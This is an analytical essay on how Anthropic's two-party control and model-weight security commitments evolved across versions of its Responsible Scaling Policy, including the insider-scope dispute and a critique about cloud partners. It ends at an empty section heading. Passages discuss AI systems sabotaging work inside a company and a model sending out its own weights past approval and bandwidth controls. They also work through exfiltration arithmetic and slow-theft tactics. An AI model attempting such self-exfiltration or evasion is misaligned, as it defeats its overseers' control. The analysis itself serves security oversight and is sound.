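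Anthropic explained two-party control much more fully in this plan than in version 1.0. An employee who wanted to access the model weights would have to confirm the request on a hardware security device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and carry as few permissions as possible. Anthropic also planned to make code review mandatory for production code, so that an employee couldn't avoid the approval requirement by changing a program that already had access. New production infrastructure would have to be defined in code, and the security team would review changes to it.

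Anthropic cited SLSA as an example of a framework it would use to improve how it built and deployed software, but did not mention the SSDF. It said it would require software packages to come with provenance data and would give researchers tools that let them work without direct access to the weights.

The plan applies two-party control only to access to weights, a narrower scope than in the July post. The rule does the most good for the least disruption there, so the narrower version was probably more realistic. It also partly clarified the vague phrase "production-critical environments."

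After October 2024, Anthropic's binding policy stated an aim, and Anthropic named the controls in a separate, non-binding document. It said that many of the planned measures were already in place but did not say which, so readers couldn't tell whether they included two-party control.

The next two versions changed little in this respect. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split its thresholds for dangerous abilities into finer steps. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security. One that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. It had not yet worked out what ASL-4 security consisted of, and in version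 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) it still planned to explain this "in a future update." Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and amended a footnote on which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard covers.

### Version 3.0 and its successors

Anthropic never gave the explanation of ASL-4. On 24 February 2026, before it reached the higher levels, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It cited RAND's judgment that security against the most capable states was not yet possible, and said that a single company might be unable to meet such standards without help from government and the rest of the industry.

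Anthropic now spreads its security commitments across several documents. The RSP sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months, describing the protections it has in place and how well they work.

Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026, mostly to clarify thresholds and change who reviews Risk Reports. None of the changes it listed concerned controls on weights. The table compares the security provisions in version 3.4 with Anthropic's promises in version 2.2. The thresholds in the two versions correspond only roughly.

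| What the model can do | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4, recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Existing ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help well-resourced teams develop new and worse weapons | ASL-4 security expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
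| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, and AI-assisted monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4, and limits on even the most privileged insiders |

In the second and third rows, Anthropic promises less for itself than it recommends for everyone. It explains that if one company paused to build strong protections while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. In version 2.2, it had expected to meet ASL-4 whatever its competitors did, but that promise was weaker than it seemed because the ASL-4 standard was undefined.

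In the first row, Anthropic recommends less for the industry than it plans for itself. It also recommends less than it did in 2023, when it wrote in version 1.0 that "labs" with ASL-3 models should harden their security against non-state attackers in general. In version 3.4, Anthropic says developers will likely need precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central controls on outside applications and software updates. Developers must still make a strong argument that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation doesn't make clear whether Anthropic still urges every frontier developer to adopt two-party control.

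For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it announced in May 2025. A report it published then listed two-party authorization among the controls. Anthropic adds that the specifics may change, as long as the measures remain "equally or more robust." Two-party authorization has thus become an example of Anthropic's current practice, and the company may replace it with anything it judges to be at least as strong.

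In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends code review for a new purpose: along with limits on access, it gives AI systems working inside a company fewer chances to sabotage the work they do. At the highest threshold, developers should also be able to argue that malicious employees with the greatest possible access couldn't use the company's AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require internal controls that apply even to the chief executive. Two-party control would be an obvious way to provide some of these, though Anthropic leaves the choice of controls open.

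In February 2026, Anthropic brought back another measure from version 1.0, indirect access to weights, as a possible pilot in which staff would work with models only through programming interfaces, never with the raw weights. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of former Roadmap entries, lists the pilot among seven candidates for ambitious security projects, but the company chose two others. The pilot would have covered all research and training, so it was stricter than the 2023 commitment. Its inclusion suggests that some of Anthropic's staff still worked with raw weights in early 2026.

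Anthropic's recommendations on cooperation with government are now broader than its July 2023 proposal. It thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. National regulation could provide this oversight, and auditors or standards organizations could do some of it sooner. Version 3.4 of the policy does not include the earlier idea of an AI sub-sector for sharing warnings about threats.

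### What it would take to break each version

Suppose that Anthropic has a model that needs ASL-3 security, and decides that Alice no longer needs Bob's approval to open its weights.

Critics could cite the sentence on multi-party controls in version 1.0 if Anthropic stopped requiring two people for a particular action. Anthropic might reply that it still required two people for another action, but dropping the control entirely would have broken the policy unless it first published a new version. The board would have had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. A designated officer also had to report shortcomings to the board and the trust each quarter.

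Under version 2.0, dropping Bob's approval would not by itself have breached the policy. Anthropic could argue that its other defenses, such as limits on how much data can leave its network, still left the weights highly protected. A critic would have had to show that the weights were not highly protected, which is very hard without seeing the systems.

Under version 3.4, the remaining protections would have to be at least as robust as before, again in Anthropic's own judgment. If an earlier Risk Report had described Bob's approval, Anthropic would have to either keep the practice or report a noteworthy change, generally in the next Risk Report. It would also have to try hard to ensure that a lasting change did not significantly raise the risk. The public might therefore learn of the change within about six months, unless Anthropic redacted the passage. In that case, Anthropic would have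 to disclose that it had redacted something and try to give a brief reason.

Version 3.4 improves on version 1.0 in one way, by requiring Anthropic to describe its protections regularly. In 2023, Anthropic promised certain controls but only a single future list of those it had built. But the policy has also lost a sentence that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

### The dispute over specific controls and general goals

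In an appendix to version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic writes that a specific list of controls for future levels of AI capability has proved "overly rigid," and that it prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. The RSP's first year provides some evidence that specific requirements can be too rigid, though it concerns model testing rather than security. Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had improved the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving their methods.

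The same episode also supports the other side. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because the policy contained a number, and a lapse can't be measured in days against a standard like "highly protected."

The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy is built on flexibility and "strong arguments," and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so "the central principle is trust." thezvi expected Anthropic mostly to do what it believed was right, but saw little in its table of plans that would constrain it. The commitments that seemed to matter most were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the need for senior approval before big advances in capability.

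The complaint about changing the contents also applies to the earlier versions. Anthropic could always rewrite the RSP with its board's approval, and it deleted the list of ASL-3 controls before the list took effect. The bigger change in version 3.0 is that missing a Roadmap goal doesn't delay a model, whereas inadequate security was supposed to do so under the earlier versions.

This weakens Anthropic's main defense of the Roadmap, which is that public goals work as a "forcing function" by making many departments cooperate on something difficult. As evidence, Anthropic says the RSP pushed it to develop its ASL-3 safeguards. But by its own account, the policy did this by requiring safeguards for training and launching new models. Anthropic completed the ASL-3 work under version 2, which had this requirement but no list of controls. Its experience is therefore good evidence that a company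 can do without a list, but poor evidence that public goals can replace the requirement.

In the Roadmap's first months, Anthropic postponed one of its security projects, a small-scale trial of working under extreme security. Ten days before the initial deadline of 15 May 2026, it moved the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it wanted the same people to work on more immediate security improvements. This may well have been the right decision, and Anthropic announced it openly, but Anthropic both set the deadline and decided whether its reason for missing it was good enough. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. Its broadest security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, so it could meet the goal and still leave out a particular control.

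*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organization GovAI, takes a middle position. It considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency, although they rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. On balance, it prefers that a company be honest about what it can do rather than make commitments it won't keep. That is a good argument when applied to security against the most capable states, which Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved alone.

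The case for leaving out two-party control is much weaker. Militaries have used two-person rules for decades, and Google has built a detailed version for its own services. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. RAND had warned that a company with an exact list of security measures might complete it and neglect its own weak points, but Anthropic could reduce that danger by keeping the general standard and adding a few firm rules. For example, it could promise that nobody will be able to open, copy or change the weights of its most capable models alone. Engineers could still choose and replace the technology, and an auditor could test whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

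Outside checks in version 3.4 are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, such as publishing its Risk Reports, but not whether its protections work. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such a review. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside reviews. It bars reviewing organizations from having a financial interest in the company.

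GovAI also worries that other developers will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But version 3.0 also says Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up if it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost. A competitor that proved no employee could open its model weights alone could therefore pressure Anthropic to match it, although Anthropic says it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

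## What Anthropic reports having put into practice

Anthropic's policy no longer names two-party control, the SSDF or SLSA, so the evidence that the company adopted them comes mostly from its own security reports. The first detailed report appeared in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but could not rule out that it did. It said it might turn them off for a model that proved less dangerous than feared.

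### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic reported adding more than 100 security controls and described some of them. It had planned them around six kinds of attack: taking over an employee's device, corrupting software that Anthropic depends on, breaking into an office, attacking its cloud systems, turning limited access into wider access, and copying data out. It also ran simulated attacks to find gaps.

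Two-party control applies to "any employee needing access to model weights" and follows the October 2024 plan. The employee uses a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A footnote points to the July 2023 post for more on this control, so Anthropic evidently regards the system as the one it had proposed.

Anthropic describes the system in only a few sentences and does not say how many people can make such requests, how long a grant lasts, whether the approver can be a close teammate, how often approvers refuse, or what happens in an emergency. Those details largely determine how easily an attacker who has taken over one employee's account could get past the system.

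Engineers must cryptographically sign every change to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. A signature shows whose key was used, but not whether anyone else has read the change. Anthropic also gave particular teams ownership of critical code and required additional reviews on "some changes." Its October 2024 plan went further, calling for mandatory review of production code, though Anthropic may have left existing rules out of its report.

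Claude helps with routine code reviews, especially of less sensitive files and of small updates to changes that colleagues have already approved. This saves time, but if Claude's approval could ever replace a person's, an engineer who fooled Claude could change code alone. Anthropic wrote that Claude augments its reviews, which leaves open whether a person must always approve too.

Anthropic says it uses SLSA for a build pipeline that verifies signatures, and that its security program incorporates standards from the SSDF. The signatures suggest that the pipeline meets at least SLSA's Build Level 2, at which the build service signs its records, but Anthropic doesn't claim any level. It also doesn't list the SSDF practices it follows.

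Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles." In its ASL-3 standard, it had anticipated 5% to 10%, and RAND expects at least 5% at SL3. The margin of 0.2 percentage points would be two employees in a company of 1,000, so a slightly stricter definition of "security-adjacent" could put Anthropic below 5%.

Partners that host Claude must apply equivalent protections, including multi-party code review and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic, so an attacker might target any of these companies' systems.

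### Limits on outgoing data

Most of the measures followed established practice, but Anthropic called one of them "more unique, experimental." The company had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Because models are large, this limit makes them slow to steal. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, compared with about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The extra time gives the security team a chance to notice the transfer and block it.

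A company can set such a limit without cutting off its customers, because text takes up little space. A service producing a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would need only 32 megabits a second to send its answers.

Bandwidth limits restrict how much Alice can take after Bob approves her request, when two-party control does little to stop her. Suppose her permission lasts four hours and she can send out data at 100 megabits a second. She could remove at most 180 gigabytes, or 9% of a two-terabyte model, before needing Bob's approval again. Removing the whole model would take twelve approvals, but only three if she first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, so the limit would have to be stricter to stop her reliably. Bandwidth limits also slow a program that leaks the weights through its own account without needing Bob's approval.

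Two-party control protects bandwidth limits in return, because the limits need exceptions. A company sending a new model to another data center won't want to wait 44 hours, so it needs some fast routes. If one engineer could open such a route alone, an attacker who took over that engineer's account could avoid the limit. The limit also has to apply to total traffic, since a thief with 20 exits at 100 megabits a second each could finish in a little over two hours. A patient thief might use only 5% of the allowance, which would take 37 days but look much more like ordinary traffic.

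In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, which implies they were not yet that low. The work had already required Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic has not published the limits. A thief could use the exact figures to plan a slow theft, but without them outsiders can't tell whether copying a model would take hours or months.

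### Ten controls in the 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic next described its defenses in February 2026, in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy. The report lists ten "notable" controls, nearly all of which had appeared in some form in May 2025.

| Control | What it does | In the May 2025 report? |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing bandwidth limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive environments | Yes, as a preliminary measure |
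| Two-party control | Makes a second employee approve access to weights and "other sensitive resources" | Yes, for weights |
| Software allowlisting | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | Yes |
| Hardware security keys | Protect employees who enter a password on a fake login page | Yes |
| Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights | Yes |
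| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside approved locations | Yes |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud users log in again every hour | Yes, but with no time given |
| Network segmentation | Hinders an intruder from moving between parts of the network | Yes |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Yes |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations | Not clearly |

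The listed controls are strongest against a thief who has stolen Alice's password. The thief would also need her security key, an approved device and an approved network location, and would then have to get past Bob. The checks on identity and location don't hinder Alice herself, so against her Anthropic has to rely mainly on Bob, the storage restrictions, the bandwidth limits and the monitoring.

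In the same appendix, Anthropic described its measures cautiously, saying that its program "attempts to implement" several layers of defense and that the bandwidth limits make large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable." For public safety reasons, it redacted a footnote to the entry on two-party control. The footnote could describe how the system works or where it falls short. The appendix does not mention SLSA or the SSDF.

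Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic described automatic checks on code. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for proposed changes whose effects didn't match their stated purpose. Other tests checked that new infrastructure code didn't break fixed rules, such as a ban on traffic between two particular machines. Such a test could catch an engineer, or an attacker using the engineer's account, trying to open a new route for taking the weights out. Claude's check mainly helped with infrastructure code, because researchers merged their code into the company's main codebase less consistently. Google had found research code similarly hard to review.

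The February report also contains some evidence on how carefully people approve requests. Before Claude runs a command on an employee's computer, the employee usually has to approve it unless it is on a list of allowed commands. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought people had probably stopped being careful because almost none of the commands were malicious. Bob could develop the same habit with Alice's requests, although he probably sees far fewer of them and knows that they concern weights. Anthropic has published nothing on how its approvers perform.

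Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, its second under the policy, covers February to July. A blog post on its cybersecurity content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls as in February. The main difference is that Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, without identifying the six. Readers therefore can't tell whether two-party control is among them. They still know more than they did in February, when the only visible redaction in the list was that single footnote.

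In the blog post, Anthropic also gives three reasons why theft of model weights will become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. Attackers, helped by more capable AI, are improving faster than defenses. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse Claude or to train a rival model on Claude's answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This last reason suggests that a company that strengthens its other safeguards also needs to strengthen its weight security.

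Anthropic now also relies on weight security to contain its own models. In an April 2026 risk report, it listed weight security among its "blocking interventions," alongside confining models to restricted environments during training. A model that tried to send out its own weights through Alice's account would have to get past Bob and the bandwidth limits, as a human thief would. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing this and wanted better arguments.

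Anthropic does not appear to have published another Risk Report by early December 2026. Under its policy, the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

### The Roadmap's security projects

The largest security goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap is to harden Anthropic's internal systems by 1 July 2027. Anthropic reasons that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. In October 2026, along with the physical security goals for its data centers, it added goals for the platforms its models run on. It increasingly runs models directly on physical machines, without a cloud provider's software in between, so it must do more of the protective work itself. The list of improvements isn't public, so outsiders won't be able to check how many Anthropic completes.

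Two smaller projects explored more extreme protection. In the first, Anthropic planned to simulate its main workflows on isolated networks with only a few restricted remote connections and matching physical security. An isolated network would protect weights better than a bandwidth limit, because a thief could not send the file out over the internet at all. But it could also make research very slow, so Anthropic wanted to measure the lost productivity before deciding.

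When Anthropic postponed the project's first phase in May 2026, it wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. The timing worried Anthropic because powerful AI might arrive within the same period.

By October, Anthropic had become more optimistic about at least part of the problem. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them, listed the controls it would need and begun to put some of these into production. It also planned to move inference systems, which run finished models to answer requests, into isolated environments "in the near future," but gave no date.

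Inference is probably the easiest place to start, because an inference server receives and returns text, whereas researchers constantly move code, data and results between systems. RAND's SL5 instead isolates all weights except those in production use. Anthropic's plan could therefore protect the copies that RAND exempts, while leaving researchers' copies on connected networks. Inference servers will still need some outside connection to serve customers, so "isolated" presumably means tightly restricted, not fully cut off.

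Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. That seems fair for the inventory, but the original description also included physical security controls, which Anthropic said it had not focused on. Anthropic also published no figure for lost productivity, which was one of the main things the project was meant to find out.

In the second project, Anthropic wanted to verify that outputs came from a specific set of weights. An attacker who got into its servers might replace or alter a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for other purposes. SLSA-style signature checks can confirm that a server is loading the right file, but they don't show what the server does afterward. To check the outputs themselves, a company could, for instance, re-run a sample of requests on a trusted machine and compare the answers.

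Anthropic built a prototype of "inference verification" that works on its production systems, though it did not explain the method. The technique makes secret changes to a model easier to detect but does nothing to stop someone from copying the weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes to and from models inside the company, which exposed one rare and harmless error. Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" but renamed it because it no longer thought it needed the narrower approach that name suggested.

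Anthropic passed over two projects it considered in February. One would have studied whether it could use confidential computing throughout research and development, and the other would have tested a program to keep vetting people in high-risk jobs. RAND's study had favored both kinds of measure. Anthropic had probably not fully adopted either by then, since it was still considering a feasibility study and a pilot.

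By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. This would fill a gap in two-party control by monitoring what a person does after someone else approves their request.

Anthropic can also choose to delay a model to allow more time for safety and security work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the company delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The delay is mainly meant to stop models from hacking other systems without permission, so it shows little about what Anthropic would do if its model weights were poorly protected.

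### Scope and timing compared with 2023

In practice, Anthropic reports a narrower form of two-party control than it recommended.

| Proposal in July 2023 | What Anthropic has reported since | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models | Two-party control for weights (May 2025), and also for "other sensitive resources" (February 2026) | Which other resources, and whether they include research clusters |
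| No persistent access to "production-critical environments" | Permission to open weights expires automatically | Whether anyone still has persistent access to related systems |
| SSDF | The security program incorporates its standards (May 2025) | Which practices |
| SLSA | The build pipeline verifies signatures (May 2025) | Which level, and whether the checks cover the weights |

"Other sensitive resources" could mean a few stores of secret keys or most of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic has not defined the phrase.

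The February 2026 report leaves some doubt about whether persistent access has ended. In it, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as those who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process weights. The mention of persistent access would be unnecessary if nobody had it. But Anthropic may have included it as a precaution, and someone with access to a system that runs a model might not be able to open the weights file.

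Anthropic also described the program as protecting ASL-3 weights. In February 2026, two of the models it still offered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had only the lighter ASL-2 protections. That fits the 2023 post, which was about the most capable models. Some of the controls may well cover ASL-2 models too, since using one system for all the weights is often simpler.

Anthropic wrote in July 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls, and it first published a full description of a working system 22 months later. The system probably took less time than that to build, because in the May 2025 report Anthropic referred to its "continued use" of two-party control, so it was already running by then. Anthropic never announced the start date. The control was in place when the first ASL-3 model came out, which is when the original RSP would have required it.

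Anthropic deserves credit for that, and starting with the weights was sensible. But it has not explained why it now describes a smaller scope than in 2023 or whether it still plans to adopt the larger one.

### What outsiders have checked

By May 2025, Anthropic held four certifications or attestations that required outside audits. SOC 2 Type 2 and CSA STAR Level 2 cover the security of services such as cloud software. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO 42001 covers how it manages AI. These four make it more likely that Anthropic has competent basic security, but none is specifically about model weights, and none shows whether an employee can get around Bob.

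Other outside experts audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which suggests they looked closely. But a design audit can miss gaps in the working system. Anthropic also hires penetration testers to attack its systems. It has not named the auditors or testers in its reports, or published what they found.

Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports has not filled this gap. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its appendix on model weights (METR, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi, who urged the Trust to request one next time.

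Some people outside the security team can see more than the public. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate February 2026 assessment with an appendix on weight security, says that technical employees can read the text redacted from the public version. Anthropic also promised to show that text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. All full-time employees can read the complete Roadmap. This access makes it risky for Anthropic to claim a security control it doesn't have, since many people could contradict it. But a disloyal employee could also read about weaknesses that the redactions hide from outsiders.

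It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic requires a second person's approval for access to weights. thezvi also points out that the company voluntarily disclosed alarming information in August, which makes its reports more credible in general. But outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of how complete the control is. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, along with better tracking of how quickly staff resolved exceptions. An exception might let a particular team or program skip the approval step, and an attacker needs to find only one. Anthropic has not published how many existed then or how many remain.

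## Attackers the controls do not cover, and the dispute over compliance

Anthropic changed a footnote on insiders in its RSP on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 protections. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), defines a basic insider as someone with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has such access or can request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but the ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has recruited or coerced.

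The term "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to an insider's access, not skill. Alice counts as a sophisticated insider because she can ask for temporary access to the weights, even if she knows little about hacking, while a brilliant hacker whose job gives them no way to get that access counts as a basic insider.

| Attacker | Did Anthropic promise protection? | Invented example |
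|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, hacktivists and terrorist groups | Yes | A gang sends Alice a fake login page |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | A rival company pays hackers to get into Anthropic's systems |
| Employees who can't request access to systems that process weights | Yes | A salesperson looks for an unlocked copy of the file |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | Alice copies the weights after Bob approves her request |
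| States using broad, untargeted methods | Yes | A spy agency scans the whole internet for one known flaw |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | No | A spy agency recruits Alice |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No | A group combines several flaws that nobody else knows about |

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended two-party control as a defense against insiders and the most advanced attackers. The control requires a colleague to approve a request for access, so it affects only employees who can make such a request. Yet Anthropic later left those employees out of the group of attackers its controls were meant to cover.

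### Why Anthropic narrowed the standard

Before the amendment, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." On its web page about RSP updates, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision." It was short, but it extended the exclusion from those insiders to every engineer who works with the weights.

Critics thought Anthropic was lowering a standard that it would soon have to meet. The timing supports them, because failing to show that it met the standard would have been painful just before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have needed temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those had failed, it would have had to delete the weights. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic would have failed to meet the standard under the old wording.

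In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that models at this level did not warrant the extra protection. Its main worry about biological weapons was that many people might use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights. For models that can do a junior researcher's work, it mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

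Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft. But the small number of possible thieves is less reassuring than Anthropic implied, because one employee could post the weights online and give everybody a model without safeguards. Anthropic could not take the weights back once they were posted, though it can fix a jailbreak. An employee who steals for money would more likely sell to a single buyer, and few people own the hardware to run such a large model, so the outcome Anthropic feared is unlikely but possible.

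Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that defending against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Nine months earlier, in 2025, it had presented this protection as unnecessary. Both explanations can be true, but the later one is closer to what critics had suspected.

### A control that comes without a promise

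Anthropic can require Bob's approval without claiming that this stops Alice. To activate the ASL-3 protections, it had to make a case that the weights were highly protected against the attackers in scope, but not against those it had excluded, such as Alice. If Bob approved every request within seconds, Alice could take the weights more easily, but her ability to do so would not in itself put Anthropic in breach of the standard.

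Bob's approval also matters for attackers the standard does cover. A criminal who takes over Alice's account is an outsider, and therefore in scope, but has the same permissions as Alice. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that a company could be highly protected against organized crime without being protected against its own engineers, since criminals often break in using an employee's access.

This objection is strong but not decisive, because security keys and approved devices can stop a criminal who is only pretending to be Alice. But if malware on her approved laptop waits until she has logged in with her key, the criminal can do almost everything she can, and Anthropic has only the defenses it would have against Alice herself.

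Anthropic's October 2024 plan included defenses against people with legitimate access: a program to encourage employees to report insider risks, simulated insider attacks, and fake model weights that would reveal anyone who opened them. The fake weights would probably work best against intruders and curious colleagues, since an engineer who uses the real file can avoid opening the fake one.

In the May 2025 footnote, Anthropic also committed to strengthening its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels. But it dropped ASL-4 in February 2026, so it no longer has a set point at which it must show that it can stop insider attacks.

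### Cloud partners and the charge that Anthropic broke its policy

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its own policy. He had raised the argument with Anthropic privately a month or two earlier, and published it the day the company announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia.

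Habryka began with Anthropic's promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, a promise that made no exception for particular companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their own data centers, so the weights are in the memory of machines that these companies control. All three also develop AI models and could learn from a competitor's. If a senior executive ordered a theft, a team could alter the access logs or secretly send a copy of the model to another machine. Habryka argued that it is extremely difficult to stop people with unlimited physical access from reading a machine's memory.

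Anthropic had published a paper on how data centers could protect a model from such people. Habryka took this as a sign that Anthropic's partners did not yet have all the protections the paper described. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a company may recommend measures that it has already begun to use.

Two-party control would do little in this scenario if the cloud company ran it. Anthropic requires its partners to have an approval step, but if an executive orders the theft, the people who request and approve access may both work for that executive. The control would be much stronger if an Anthropic employee had to approve access, and stronger still if the hardware enforced this, so that a technician couldn't get around it by opening the machine.

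Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. Habryka objected that a safety policy should mean what a reasonable reader takes it to mean, but did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. Others thought even 6% was too high, since a company caught stealing from its own customer could face criminal charges and lose far more than it gained.

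### The reply from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including clouds. He understandably would not discuss particular partners, so readers had to take his answer on trust.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, first replied that the May 2025 footnote put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Karnofsky took "insiders" to include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support this. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, as did the people Habryka had asked. Habryka estimated that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people out of scope, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

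Karnofsky understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access. But the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights," and Karnofsky wasn't sure why. A data center manager may be able to reach such a system without permission to open the weights. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, that manager is not a sophisticated insider and is therefore in scope.

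Karnofsky and Habryka therefore ended up disagreeing mainly about whether Anthropic was highly protected against partners' staff who could reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that it was, but did not know all the details and was not the one making the decision. Habryka thought it probably was not.

Another commenter offered some evidence on Anthropic's side. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software on which its cloud runs, so that not even its most privileged staff can log in and read customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. This is a good answer to the worry that an administrator could log in and copy the file, but a weaker one to Habryka's worry about a skilled team with tools and plenty of time alone with the machine. The review also did not cover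 Google's and Microsoft's own systems.

Habryka showed that Anthropic's written promise was broader or vaguer than its staff had intended, but did not show that anyone could steal the weights. An independent test could settle much of the dispute. Experts could get a data center technician's access to a machine running a harmless model of similar size and try to extract the model's weights. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in partners' data centers, so Anthropic should already have a written argument that an outside expert could check.

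The policy also gave Anthropic the final say on what its text meant. If the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic wrote, it would follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and then aim to clarify the text in the next update. Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer wording.

Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 under the next update, version 3.0. The report still listed corporate espionage among the threats Anthropic's program was meant to stop, and the company still offered Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka's question about the wording remains open, because the report's sections on weight security do not explain whether a partner's employees count as insiders, and they define the excluded group in two slightly different ways. One definition covers anyone who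 can request temporary access, while the other separately mentions insiders with persistent access.

### States that target Anthropic

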